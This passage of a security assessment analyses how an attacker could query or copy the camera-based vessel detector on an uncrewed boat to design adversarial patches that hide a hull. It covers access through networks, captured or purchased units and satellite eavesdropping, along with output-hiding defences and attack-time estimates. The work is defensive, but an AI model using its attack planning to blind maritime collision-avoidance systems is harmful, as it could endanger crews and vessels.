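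The sea trials of the poisoned detector give some idea of the problem. Walter and colleagues had trained the detector to respond to a coloured pattern, which should make the pattern easier to get through a camera than an unfinished adversarial patch, but the result still depended on the conditions. They tried patterns from A4 size up to PVC sheets of a metre or more. Bright patterns worked at greater distances than marine camouflage, and the detector was more likely to pick up large patterns from far away. The sun's position made a considerable difference, and salt or water drops on the camera housing seemed to weaken both the attack and ordinary detection. The team did not measure these effects separately.

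Such changes can easily hide the small differences between candidates that a search depends on. Staging works better for coarse questions, such as whether the boat stops for a kayak or for a hull under a tarpaulin, and for a final test of a patch the attacker has already designed elsewhere.

The attacker also risks discovery. While the link is working, the operators see video from the same camera, and a boat that stays ahead of their vessel while showing a series of coloured panels would look odd. During a dropout nobody ashore can see the video, but the attacker would have to know when the link had failed or find a way to interrupt it.

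### Data altered on the onboard network

An attacker who can change images between the camera and the detector controls every pixel, whatever the weather. Walter and colleagues note that the Bauza's computers share an onboard network, which conventional malware might enter through a weakness in the software or configuration. The attacker could then manipulate the detector's input to influence what the boat does. The researchers recommend a conventional penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the computers. A full test was outside the scope of their assessment, so how hard the network is to enter remains unknown.

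An intruder might break in remotely, or might need only a short time at a machine. The team delivered the malware that tampered with the training data by plugging in a USB device that imitates a keyboard, and Windows 11's antivirus software did not detect the malware. The attack targeted the developers' computers, so it doesn't show that the boat's computers are equally exposed, but it does show how a disgruntled employee, the team's own example, could help an outsider.

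Altering a live video feed is harder than querying the model. Walter and colleagues give the refresh rate as 60 frames a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds to compute a disturbance for each frame, and current methods take longer. Querying has no such deadline, because the attacker can submit variations of one saved image at any pace the system allows. But each submitted image replaces a real frame, so the operators will notice if their video comes from the same stream. An intruder who can run programs on the detector's computer could avoid this by starting a second instance of the detector. The same intruder could probably also copy the model file and query the copy without further access to the boat.

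### Harbour, storage and transport

A small uncrewed vessel spends much of its time ashore, where marina staff, hauliers, repair contractors and thieves can get near it. The Bauza was out of use for years, but this was before the dropout protection module, so nobody could have queried a detector on it then. A boat laid up today with a detector installed would be more exposed.

An attacker with access to the boat ashore could show the detector pictures on a screen in front of the camera, and may not need to open the electronics to do this. In a shed, the camera is still and the light is constant, so the pictures would reach the detector much more consistently than objects at sea. The attacker would still need to see the output, which probably means connecting to the onboard computer.

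There may also be copies of the model outside the boat. The Yellow Tin carried the same detector and would presumably be easier to steal than the Bauza. Walter and colleagues trained the model on a cloud service, where a stolen password might be enough to reach it. Under RED-AI, assessors also check what happens to a model at the end of its life, since a discarded computer can still have a working detector on it. An attacker can choose the least protected copy, so a strong lock on the Bauza does little good if the Yellow Tin is in an open boat park.

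### Captured and lost vessels

Iran seized three American uncrewed vessels within a few days in 2022. All were Saildrone Explorers, small craft that the U.S. Fifth Fleet was using to monitor shipping. On the night of 29 August, the fleet found an Iranian support ship towing one of them in the Gulf. The fleet sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians disconnected the towline and left about four hours later (U.S. Navy, 2022). On 1 September, the Iranian warship *Jamaran* lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers were nearby and responded immediately, but the Iranians kept the craft from about 2 p.m. until 8 a.m. the next day, according to a second statement by the U.S. Navy (2022). A boat like the Bauza, with no warships near it, could be held for much longer.

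The two craft came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor's *Cameras missing from US Navy drones briefly seized by Iran, Pentagon says* (2022) reports that it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken the cameras or they had come loose as the crew hauled the craft aboard.

Whether the Iranians obtained a perception model is also unclear. The navy described the technology as commercially available and said that it stored nothing sensitive or classified, but this doesn't rule out a ship detector, because a commercial one need not be classified. Saildrone's *Eyes and Ears at Sea* describes a surveillance version of its craft that has a 360-degree camera system with a built-in graphics processor. A model developed from some four million images runs on the craft and alerts the user when it finds a vessel. The chipmaker NVIDIA also describes Saildrones that detect vessels with an onboard computing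 module. But a presentation by Saildrone (2022), from the March before the seizures, lists the cameras with target detection as optional, so a craft could sail without them. The accounts of the seizures do not specify which equipment these three carried. If they were the surveillance version, the detector might have been running on hardware inside the missing camera systems.

The war between Russia and Ukraine has left a number of explosive drone boats in other people's hands, although often not for long:

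- In September 2022 an uncrewed boat turned up on a beach near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, as described in Naval News' *Ukraine’s New Weapon To Strike Russian Navy In Sevastopol*. Photographs showed a forward-facing sensor. Russian authorities reportedly took the boat out to sea and blew it up, according to Coffee or Die, an American magazine.
- On 3 April 2024 a capsized boat with a warhead of about 500 kilograms appeared in Romanian waters. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Sea Drone Found In Black Sea Is American Boat* gives 5 April as the date on which Romanian forces reportedly destroyed it.
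- In September 2025 Turkish fishermen found a Magura, a Ukrainian naval drone. Turkish forces disabled it, towed it to a secure place and inspected it before destroying it, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Lost Magura Drone Destroyed in Turkey*. The War Zone's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* mentions a video from the same month that supposedly shows Russians with another captured Magura. Where and when someone filmed it is unknown.

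The explosives probably shortened these inspections because they gave the finders a good reason to destroy the boats. Someone who captures an unarmed survey vessel would not have that reason.

The most thorough public examination took place in Greece. In May 2026 a fisherman found a drone carrying explosives in a coastal cave on the island of Lefkada, and the authorities moved it to a naval base (Martin, 2026, *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'*). Greece says the drone is Ukrainian, which Kyiv denies. Eight days after the discovery, *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* (Souliotis and Maltezou, 2026) reported that intelligence and military units had been dismantling and reverse-engineering it. The investigators had almost finished the technical analysis but had yet to decode some encrypted data. A well-equipped state can evidently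 examine most of a captured boat in about a week, and encryption can delay the rest.

None of these reports mentions a perception model, and some of the boats may not have had one, but newer boats might. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service presented an upgraded Sea Baby drone with AI-assisted targeting that distinguishes friend from foe. The drone also has several layers of self-destruct systems to prevent capture, according to *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone it says can strike anywhere* (Blackburn, 2025), so the service evidently considers capture a realistic possibility.

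### Buying the same product

Bauza's 2023 detector was never on sale, but other ship detectors are. SEA.AI, an Austrian company, makes camera systems that warn crews of other boats, floating objects and people in the water. Its *Offshore* product page lists a unit with three cameras and a processor in one housing from $10,990 before tax. The unit makes three detections a second, so the 2,000 queries of the Plymouth patch search would take about eleven minutes if each detection counted as a query. Caulfield writes in *SEA.AI Navigates the Future With AI at the Helm* that the company has a database of more than nine million annotated marine objects and that its systems suit anything from pleasure boats to government ships. An attacker who bought a unit would benefit from that training without collecting any photographs.

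LOOKOUT, an American competitor, sells a processor for $9,995 that analyses images on board. The boat owners' association BoatUS reports that a simpler processor costs $4,995 and the matching camera $3,995. Connecting to LOOKOUT's cloud service is optional, so a buyer could presumably run the unit offline, where the company could not see unusual queries. Neither company says on its product page how it protects the trained model.

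A purchased unit may not match the one on a particular vessel. The vessel may have a different software version, other settings or a larger unit from the same range. Two of the three cameras in SEA.AI's unit are thermal, and a picture on a screen shows up on a thermal camera only as a flat, slightly warm rectangle. To control everything the model receives, a buyer would therefore have to bypass the cameras and feed in data directly, which means opening the unit and understanding its electronics.

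Work on a Tesla shows what that can involve. The researchers obtained the computer that runs Autopilot, the car's driving assistance system, from a recent model. Its chip checks the signature of each piece of software before running it, as the electronics company Keysight (2024) explains. The researchers used equipment they had built to disturb the chip's supply voltage and gained full control of the computer. They could then extract program code, user data and a cryptographic key unique to that computer, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

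According to the description of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the hardware's security protects Tesla's code and machine-learning models from competitors and also keeps outsiders from camera recordings that could help them investigate crashes. The researchers wanted to recover such data, not to test how the car's perception responds to hostile images. Their work is still a useful guide to the access an attacker would need to reach a well-protected model. They needed the computer itself, specialised equipment and undisturbed time on a bench, but not a car on the road.

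### Would an attacker with access simply take control?

Walter and colleagues doubt that an attacker with access to the onboard computer would bother to deceive the detector. They argue that someone who can alter the camera's images while the boat is under way could probably take over the computer that steers the boat "through simpler methods".

To query the detector with chosen images, an attacker has to reach the boat's electronics. Anyone who can do that can probably also give the boat orders directly. Direct orders work at once, whereas a search takes thousands of queries and may fail, so an attacker with access would have no reason to query.

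An attacker who can reach the boat and wants to take it immediately has little reason to attack its perception model. The Iranian crew in the Gulf needed only a towline. The model may still be worth attacking if the vessel's designers have separated the camera system from the steering, because someone who can tamper with the images may then be unable to give orders. Walter and colleagues do not say whether the Bauza's network separates the two.

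The argument is weaker when access is brief. An attacker alone with a boat at a quay for ten minutes may be able to take control of its computer, but controlling a moored boat is of little use, and the owner may discover the change before the next voyage. In the same ten minutes, the attacker could copy the model file, then spend months at home searching for an adversarial patch to use when the boat is at sea.

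It is also weaker when the attacker is targeting other vessels. Taking over one boat gives the attacker control of only that boat, but a weakness in its detector may exist on every craft with the same model. For a demonstration to the US Coast Guard, Saildrone planned to station six craft in a line south of Oahu to detect passing vessels. An attacker who captured one and learned how to hide a hull from its detector could try to pass the other five undetected.

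An attacker may also want a collision to look like an accident. Taking over a computer can leave evidence, such as altered software or a log entry for an order that no operator gave. A detector that fails to report a boat in the rain looks much more like an ordinary malfunction. But a patch that fools the detector would be visible in any recording from the camera, and LOOKOUT's processor, for example, stores hundreds of hours of video.

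In all three cases the attacker has a reason to study the detector instead of seizing the boat, but studying it does not always require querying the boat's own equipment. If the model file is readable, the attacker can copy it and use open-box methods. Querying the equipment becomes worthwhile when the attacker has the hardware but cannot read the model, as might happen with a captured boat whose files are encrypted. The running detector still produces labels and boxes for whatever the camera sees, so a captor who can switch the unit on and read those outputs can query it without breaking the encryption.

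## What an attacker can learn of the model's outputs

To query a model, an attacker must both present an input and learn something about the output. Suppose someone motors ahead of the Bauza and holds up 2,000 painted panels without finding out which ones the detector missed. Some may have worked, but the attacker can't tell which, so each panel is a separate guess, no better informed than the first. Displaying a finished patch doesn't require feedback, but that is an attempted attack rather than a query.

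The attacker also has to match each output to its input. A delay in getting the outputs hinders some attacks more than others. An attacker who could read a boat's logs only after each voyage would need 100 voyages to repeat the Plymouth patch search, one for each generation of candidates. Delay matters less for copying a model, because the attacker can collect thousands of images first and the outputs afterwards.

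On the Bauza, an attacker might get outputs from the screens in the ROC, the link to shore, the computers aboard or the boat's movements.

### Screens in the remote operations centre

Published examples of the operator's display show confidence scores to two decimal places. Walter and colleagues treat only the operators as having access to the display, but a trainee, visitor or contractor in the room can also read it, as can anyone who later watches a recording. An insider could read out the scores to an accomplice on the water. Matching outputs to inputs would be easy because the video shows the accomplice's panel with its score beside it, but everyone else in the room would see the panel too.

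Walter and colleagues have already published a picture of the detector at work during the NATO exercise and given its scores for several boats. A few scores for scenes that someone else chose are of little use in a search, because the attacker cannot test a second input. A long demonstration video with the boxes visible would be more useful, because every frame would pair an image with the detector's output, which is the training data an extraction attack needs. Ten minutes at 30 frames a second would give 18,000 pairs, although most would be nearly identical. The Plymouth team found no policies or risk assessments on adversarial attacks, so staff may have had no reason to treat such a recording as sensitive.

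### The link to shore

While the satellite link is working, the vessel sends the model's labels and scores ashore. Two studies have measured how much traffic an outsider can read from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator.

In *A Tale of Sea and Sky* (2020), Pavur, Moser and colleagues tested VSAT, a type of satellite broadband that many ships use. They worked from Europe with a home satellite dish and a tuner card, bought for less than $400. They recorded 24 hours of traffic from each of four channels on two satellites, then a week from each of two providers. The recordings came to about 1.3 terabytes, from a service area of 26 million square kilometres.

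None of the four networks appeared to encrypt traffic by default, and the researchers found no fully encrypted service in a brief review of 11 more streams. The recordings included more than 9,000 active network addresses. From a random sample of 100, the researchers traced 26 to an owner or fleet. They linked 12 of those 26 to a particular vessel or, in one case, a polar research station.

With cheap equipment, the software recovered only 40 to 60 per cent of the data units completely and parts of another 10 to 25 per cent. It lost long packets more often than short ones. A list of detections is much shorter than a video frame, so more of it would probably get through. An attacker who received half the lists would have to present each candidate twice on average.

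In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) used about $600 of consumer equipment in San Diego to record signals from 411 transponders, the relays that satellites carry, on 39 satellites. Half of the links contained unencrypted internet traffic. Some of the traffic came from US military-owned ships. These ships encrypted part of their traffic, but the researchers could still read the ships' names in the data that set up internet phone calls.

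They also found encryption that did not work as its owners presumably expected. T-Mobile's phone traffic passed through an encryption layer whose cipher left the data unchanged. KPU, an Alaskan telecoms company, had an encrypted tunnel that ended at the satellite modem, so the data crossed the satellite link unencrypted. A KPU customer used that link only when the main one was down. An uncrewed vessel with a backup link could have the same weakness, and its owner might not notice for a long time.

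Neither study reports any perception data from a vessel. The researchers mostly recorded traffic from shore to ships and other remote terminals, which a satellite broadcasts over a huge area. A vessel's detections travel from ship to shore, and the satellite sends them down in a narrower beam, so an eavesdropper would probably have to be near the ground station. The shore-to-ship traffic would include steering orders, but these reveal the operator's decisions, not the detector's output. That traffic would include detections only if the people receiving them were also at the remote end of a satellite link, for example in a temporary ROC on another ship.

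The Bauza uses Starlink, whose satellites fly in low orbits. Starlink states that its satellites carry only encrypted user traffic, so an attacker who took over a satellite could not read it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) did not study low-orbit systems in *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*. They understand that the links are encrypted but have not verified it. The two studies therefore give little reason to think that an outsider could intercept and read the Bauza's labels.

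Starlink's encryption, however, protects the data only on the company's own network. The data then cross other networks to reach the ROC, so they need encryption all the way from the boat to the ROC. Walter and colleagues do not say whether the module encrypts its output. They also do not say whether labels travel over the short-range radio link that the boat can use to take orders for precise work such as docking. Zhang and colleagues advise satellite users to encrypt at every layer, so that one failure does not expose everything.

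### The computers aboard

An intruder who controls the boat's internal computer can see more of the model's outputs than the operators can. The intruder could make the software also report candidate detections that score below the 0.3 threshold, and could then watch a hull's score fall from 0.28 to 0.15 after the hull had disappeared from the operators' screen.

If the software keeps logs, an attacker could collect weeks of output in a single visit. The logs would be most useful with the matching video, since scores and times alone do not show what was in front of the camera.

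An attacker may also be able to read the model's outputs from the vessel's wiring. The 2022 paper *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* states that most shipboard sensors and systems exchange data in a format called NMEA 0183, which has no confidentiality protection and no way to authenticate a message. If a vessel's perception system sends its contacts to the navigation computer in this format, any device that can receive the messages can also read them.

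### The boat's movements

The vessel's movement is the only output that an outsider can observe without breaking into anything. Walter and colleagues recognise this but do not work out how much the movement could reveal.

A person steers the boat while the link is up. If the boat turns away from a kayak, a watcher learns only that the operator decided to turn. The operator can see the kayak in the video whether or not the detector draws a box around it, so the detector might have missed it.

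When the link is down, any detection that scores 0.3 or more makes the boat loiter, so a score of 0.31 has the same effect as a score of 0.95. An attacker watching the boat therefore learns at most whether a detection reached the threshold, which is hard-label feedback. That detection may not be of the attacker's panel, since a buoy behind it would also make the boat loiter.

The loiter mode restricts the attacker further. Once a detection has stopped the boat, it waits until the ROC restores the connection, so the attacker can get only one "yes" per dropout, though they may collect several "no" results before that.

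This rule makes most searches impractical. An attacker who wants to hide a hull starts with one that the detector picks up, so the first candidate stops the boat. If nearly all of the 2,000 candidates in the Plymouth search had left the score above 0.3, testing them through the boat's movements would have taken nearly 2,000 dropouts. Searches designed for labels alone don't start with a detected hull, but they repeatedly cross the decision boundary. Measuring one distance takes about ten queries, and roughly half would end in a detection, so each measurement would use up about five dropouts.

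A "no" is also risky for the attacker, because a 1,400-kilogram boat that has not detected the attacker's object is still moving toward it.

The watcher also needs to know when the module is in control, which is sometimes public knowledge. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global outage in August 2025 left US Navy uncrewed vessels bobbing off California. Vessels that stop when the link fails give a watcher no information about their perception models, but the Bauza's module keeps the boat working through an outage, so its movements are informative. Most dropouts probably affect one boat for a short time, so a watcher would have to guess when they begin or find a way to cause them.

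Larger vessels are easier to follow from a distance. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* explains that ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which regularly broadcasts their course and speed. Anyone with a receiver in range can record how such a ship manoeuvres without seeing it. The Bauza is far too small for this rule.

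A more capable system could also reveal more. The 2023 module responds the same way to every object, but Walter and colleagues consider a future version that would not change course for a seabird. Whether the boat reacted would then depend partly on the class the detector assigned. The commercial navigation system ordered for the Bauza in 2025 includes collision avoidance, so the boat's movements may no longer be limited to stopping and carrying on.

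### Putting numbers on the secrecy

These outputs can be compared by how much information they carry, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An output with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and reaches that maximum only if all the values are equally likely.

A score given to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it can carry at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits. The Bauza's display has 72 possible outputs (71 values from 0.30 to 1.00, or no detection), so it can carry at most about 6.2 bits.

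A watcher who sees only whether the boat stops gets at most 1 bit, and less if the observation is unreliable. If it is wrong with probability $q$, and equally often in both directions, the limit is

$$C = 1-H(q),\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

$H$ is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain a two-way outcome is. For $q=0.3$ it is about 0.88, which leaves 0.12 bits. The 30 per cent error rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often a watcher would misread the Bauza. Planned turns, drifting and other traffic could all cause mistakes.

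| What the attacker sees | Upper limit per query |
|---|---|
| Score to two decimals | 6.7 bits |
| Score to one decimal | 3.5 bits |
| One of eight distinguishable manoeuvres | 3 bits |
| Yes or no, always correct | 1 bit |
| Yes or no, wrong 30% of the time | 0.12 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits |

An attacker often learns much less than the limit. If the boat stops for 95 per cent of the attacker's candidates, even a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer carries only about 0.29 bits of information on average, because the attacker could have predicted most of the results.

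These limits set only a minimum on the number of queries an attack needs, so the ratio of 6.7 to 0.12 does not mean that an attack by movement needs 56 times as many queries as one that uses scores. If exactly one pattern in a million hides a boat, identifying it takes about 20 bits, which three scores could carry in theory. Real searches need far more scores, because each score shows how well one pattern worked and very little about the other 999,999. With the unreliable yes-or-no answer, the same task would take at least about 170 queries, and in practice far more.

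An attack can also be quicker than this example suggests, because many patterns may work and the attacker may start with one prepared on another model. Bits per query don't reflect this preparation.

Some of the information in a model's output is useless to an attacker. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the position and size of a bounding box can carry about 40 bits, far more than the score, but most of this information only confirms where the attacker put the object.

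### Withholding, rounding and disturbing the outputs

The Plymouth team's suggestions for protecting the outputs differ a good deal in how much they would help.

Withholding the scores has the clearest effect, but the operator uses them. A compromise would be to show them to the operator but leave them out of logs, recordings and anything the boat transmits to other people. The display could also show the scores as three bands, such as low, medium and high. With "no detection" as a fourth possibility, this reduces the limit to 2 bits, not counting the class and the box.

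Rounding hides small improvements in an attack. If the display rounds to one decimal, a boat with a score of 0.82 appears as 0.8 until its score falls below 0.75, so a search that lowers the score in steps of 0.01 seems to make no progress until then. At sea, however, the score varies from frame to frame, so an attacker who can take many rounded readings can average them to get close to the true score.

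Attackers can average out random noise in the same way. If the module added noise to the score that controls the boat, a real vessel's score of 0.32 could drop below the threshold, and the Bauza might keep going towards that vessel. Adding noise only to the copy that the boat sends ashore avoids this danger, but a watcher could still learn just as much from the boat's movements.

An ensemble, a group of models that make different errors, can help against a watcher. Suppose the boat stops whenever any one of three detectors reports an object. If a pattern fools only two of them, the boat still stops, and the watcher cannot tell that the pattern almost worked. However, the boat also makes more unnecessary stops. If each detector raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one does so about 14 per cent of the time.

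Two defences from 2026 distort the scores in ways that are harder to average out. One of them, described in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), alters an image classifier's reported probabilities to point an attacker's search in the wrong direction, but keeps the top label the same. The distortion is not random, so repeating a query doesn't remove it. With 1,000 queries allowed per image, the defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack against one classifier from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent, while random noise on the outputs reduced it only to 64.1 per cent. Against a transformer-based classifier, the defence reduced it from 97.9 to 33.8 per cent, and two versions of the attack adapted to such defences did no better. The method adds about 15 per cent to the model's running time.

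Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, first broke an earlier defence called AAA. In its simplest form, AAA makes the reported margin between the top two labels rise when the true margin falls slightly, so a search that follows the reported values goes the wrong way. The researchers' attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. With 2,500 queries per image, one classifier protected by AAA labelled 79.9 per cent of images correctly under the ordinary attack, but only 17.5 per cent under the reversing one.

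Their own defence divides the margin into narrow bands. In some bands the reported value rises with the true value, and in others it falls as the true value rises. The attacker cannot tell which kind of band a result comes from. With this defence, the same classifier stayed at least 66.3 per cent accurate against all four tactics they tried. Without a defence, the ordinary attack reduced its accuracy to 3.1 per cent.

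Neither method would help the Bauza much. Both are meant for services whose customers might be attackers, so they give honest users and attackers the same distorted scores. On the boat, the scores are for the operator. The method of Javeri and colleagues changed the reported probabilities by an average total of 0.58 per image, out of a possible 2, and distortion that large could mislead an operator who relies on the scores. Encrypting the link lets the operator see the true scores while hiding them from eavesdroppers.

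Both methods also leave the predicted label unchanged. The equivalent on a boat would leave the decision to stop unchanged, so someone watching the boat would learn as much as before. Fu and colleagues say that their defence neither helps nor harms against attacks that use only labels. Both teams tested only classifiers. A detector would need a different version, because the relevant margin is between the score and the threshold, not between two labels.

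Defences that alter the model's scores are more promising for a ship detector that anyone can buy, because the buyer may be the attacker. They would work only if the hardware also prevented the buyer from reading the unaltered scores.

### The objection that secrecy is a weak defence

Security engineers generally distrust protection that depends on secrecy, and they have reason to in this case. Hiding the detector's scores does not stop a pattern from fooling it, and an attacker who sees only labels can still search for such a pattern.

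Javeri and colleagues describe label-only attacks as often needing more queries than attacks that use scores. The highest label-only figure given earlier was 50,000 queries, for forcing one particular wrong label on a classifier.

How much the extra queries matter depends on where the attacker is working. With a purchased unit that makes three detections a second, even that many queries take less than five hours, so secrecy is a weak defence. For someone watching the Bauza from another boat, even a few dozen detections would take a few dozen dropouts. Keeping the scores secret is worthwhile at sea because it leaves an outsider with only the boat's movements to go by, but it doesn't stop the same person from querying a similar detector at home.

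## Conditions at sea, query rates and the time an attack takes

An attacker searching by trial and error compares each output with the previous one. At sea the output changes even when the attacker changes nothing, so a lower score may be due to a better pattern or just to more water on the lens. To find out which, the attacker has to repeat the query, which adds time to the attack.

### Why the same object gives different outputs

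The colours on a hull are bright and distinct when the sun is behind the camera, but when the sun is behind the hull, the camera records a dark shape surrounded by glare, and much of a painted pattern disappears. Spray leaves drops on the camera housing that blur parts of the image. When the drops dry they leave salt, which scatters light and lowers the contrast. Salt builds up over hours, so a pattern that an attacker shows in the afternoon may reach the detector less clearly than one shown in the morning. Waves tilt both boats, and a crest can hide the lower half of a hull.

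Distance reduces the number of pixels that an object covers. An object $W$ metres wide at a distance of $d$ metres has a width in pixels of

$$w=\frac{fW}{d},\qquad f=\frac{I}{2\tan(\theta/2)},$$

where $I$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's field of view. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, use this relation to calculate boxes around vehicles filmed at known distances. The Bauza's camera records in 4K, according to Walter and colleagues, which usually means 3,840 pixels across. With an assumed field of view of 90 degrees, a sheet 2 metres wide covers about 38 pixels at 100 metres, and the long side of an A4 sheet covers fewer than 6. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. At 640 pixels across, the large sheet would be six pixels wide and the A4 sheet one, which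 is too small to show any pattern.

Motion blurs the details further. If the boat pitches at 10 degrees a second, the full-size image shifts by about 3 pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second.

Some cameras also compress their images, which removes fine detail. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured how well altered images keep their effect on a classifier after JPEG compression, using 150 images for each attack. Only 2 per cent of the images from SimBA, which makes small, scattered changes, lost less than 0.05 of their confidence score for the wrong label. The figure was 15.3 per cent for Square Attack, which recolours whole squares, and 18.7 per cent for the team's own attack, which smooths its changes. An attacker whose images pass through such a camera would therefore do better with coarse patterns.

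This variation matters most when the score is close to the detection threshold. Suppose a pattern lowers a boat's score to 0.274 on average, just under the Bauza's threshold of 0.3, and the score varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation follows a normal curve, the score will still reach 0.3 in about 30 per cent of frames, and an attacker who judged the pattern by a single frame would be wrong that often. Searches that use only labels make most of their queries near the threshold, where such mistakes are most common.

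### What the Plymouth sea trials found

The best evidence from a working vessel comes from the sea trials of the poisoned detector, where sunlight, the size and brightness of the pattern, and salt and water on the camera housing all affected the result. Walter and colleagues found that the detector picked up the pattern most consistently when the sun was behind the boat and lit whatever lay ahead. The sun also affected ordinary detection, which the team notes is why operators often add other sensors, such as infrared cameras.

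The largest patterns were PVC sheets of 2 by 1 metres. Their longer range matches the formula for apparent size, by which an A4 sheet at 15 metres looks as wide as a 2-metre sheet at 100 metres.

Conditions that weaken a pattern the detector has learned to recognise would probably weaken a half-developed patch at least as much. But the team reports no detection rates by distance, light or sea state. It suggests a study that varies the size, printing material, sun's position, sea, reflections and target object, but says this is outside the scope of its work. The trials therefore support the claim that conditions affect detection, but they provide no error rate to use in a calculation.

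Bad conditions also don't always help the defender. If salt on the housing hides a boat from the detector, the Bauza may hit the boat without any attack. An attacker showing a pattern at the time would wrongly conclude that it worked.

*Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* reports the group's earlier trials, in which several attacks worked against real vessels, with consequences of varying severity. The attacks' effects differed from those in laboratories, so an assessor can't simply apply a laboratory success rate to a vessel.

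### Designing a patch for many views

An attacker who knows that the view will change can optimise a patch for its average score over many views, but this takes more queries. Walter and colleagues give an objective that varies the image and the patch's position, rotation and size. A patch used at sea would also need to work with glare, blur and a dirty lens. Three positions of the sun, three distances, three sea states and two states of the lens make 54 combinations. Scoring 2,000 candidate patches on one image of each combination would take 108,000 queries.

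An attacker with a copy of the model can produce these views by editing photographs, but at sea the views depend on the weather. An attacker who shows one pattern at noon and another at four o'clock cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of the light. Alternating the two patterns under the same light makes the comparison fairer but requires more queries.

### A formula for the time

Call each presentation of a pattern, together with the observation of what follows, a look. A search with $N$ queries that repeats each one $r$ times needs $N\times r$ looks. If the attacker can manage $q$ looks per day (here $q$ is a rate, not an error probability), the search takes

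$$T=\frac{N\times r}{q}$$

days.

Nobody has measured $q$ for the Bauza, so five minutes per look is an illustrative figure. In that time the attacker has to change the pattern, get into position ahead of the boat, hold the pattern in view and record the result. At that rate, the attacker gets 12 looks an hour, or 288 a day if the work never stops.

The number of repeats depends on how often a single look misleads. Suppose that the attacker sees only "yes" or "no", that each answer is wrong with probability $e$, and that the errors are independent. If the attacker takes an odd number of looks and accepts the majority answer, that answer is wrong with probability

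$$P_{\text{wrong}}=\sum_{k=(r+1)/2}^{r}\binom{r}{k}e^{k}(1-e)^{r-k}.$$

For $e=0.3$, the error is just above 5 per cent after 15 looks and 4 per cent after 17. Getting it below 5 per cent takes only 3 looks if each answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but more than 60 if each is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

| Size of search | At sea, one look per query | At sea, 17 looks per query | Bench copy, 60 images a second |
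|---|---|---|---|
| 200 queries | 17 hours | 12 days | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 queries | 7 days | 118 days | 33 seconds |
| 25,000 queries | 87 days | about 4 years | 7 minutes |

The first row is a hypothetical case in which the attacker already has a good starting pattern. The middle row is the size of the Plymouth patch search, and the last is the upper limit for the group's longest search in 2025.

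The column without repeats is too optimistic for an attacker who sees only the boat's movements. A label-only search halves an interval about ten times to measure one distance to the decision boundary, and a wrong answer can send it into the wrong half. If each answer is right 70 per cent of the time, all ten are right in only about 3 per cent of attempts. With 17 looks per answer, this rises to about 66 per cent. An evolutionary search tolerates mistakes better because it keeps many candidates at once, but a 4 per cent error rate would still give about 80 wrong answers in 2,000.

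The table also assumes that the attacker works around the clock. With eight hours of usable light a day and suitable weather on half of the days, work at sea takes six times as long as the table shows. The 2,000-query search would then take 42 days without repeats and almost two years with them.

### What shortens the time

Good preparation can greatly reduce $N$. In the classifier test mentioned earlier, half of the attacks needed 12 queries or fewer when they started from a pattern prepared on another model. At five minutes a look, 12 queries take an hour with one look each, or 17 hours with 17 looks each. Results from digital images may not carry over to a boat, but the difference between 17 hours and 118 days is large enough that preparation matters more than anything the attacker does on the water.

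An attacker can also reduce the number of repeats by stopping once the answer is clear. Suppose the attacker keeps looking until one answer has come up four more times than the other. If each look is wrong 30 per cent of the time, this takes about nine looks on average and leaves an error of about 3 per cent, slightly lower than with a fixed 17 looks. The 2,000-query search then takes about 65 days instead of 118.

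An attacker can increase $q$ by querying several vessels with the same detector. Following six vessels, with one boat for each, would reduce the attack time from 118 days to about 20 if the cameras and settings matched closely enough to combine the results. The attacker would need six crews, and six times as many people might notice.

Showing several patterns on each pass helps only if the attacker can tell which of them the detector reported. An attacker who can read the detector's boxes gets a separate result for every pattern, but one who can only watch the boat gets a single result for the whole group, because any detection makes the boat stop. If the boat continues, the attacker learns in one pass that every pattern went undetected, but this rarely happens early in a search because most patterns fail.

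If an accomplice in the ROC read out the scores, the attacker could collect the 50 readings per pattern estimated earlier in a single pass. If waves arrive every five seconds and the attacker counts one reading per wave, each pattern would take about four minutes. The 2,000-query search would then take about six days, with no further repeats.

### What lengthens the time

One minute of video at 60 frames a second contains 3,600 images, but most are nearly the same, so it provides far fewer than 3,600 independent repeats. Glare that causes a detection error in one frame will usually cause one in the next. When van Lier and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on video at 30 frames a second, they used only every fifteenth frame because neighbouring frames differed little and gave the detector no new information.

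Errors can stay correlated for much longer than half a second. If the correlation between any two looks is $\rho$, then $r$ looks are worth only

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when the attacker averages them. With $\rho=0.2$, which might describe looks taken on one afternoon with the same salt on the lens, 17 looks are worth about four. However many looks the attacker takes that afternoon, they can never be worth more than $1/\rho=5$. A majority of five independent answers is still wrong about 16 per cent of the time if each is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The attacker has to come back on other days, when the light and the lens are different.

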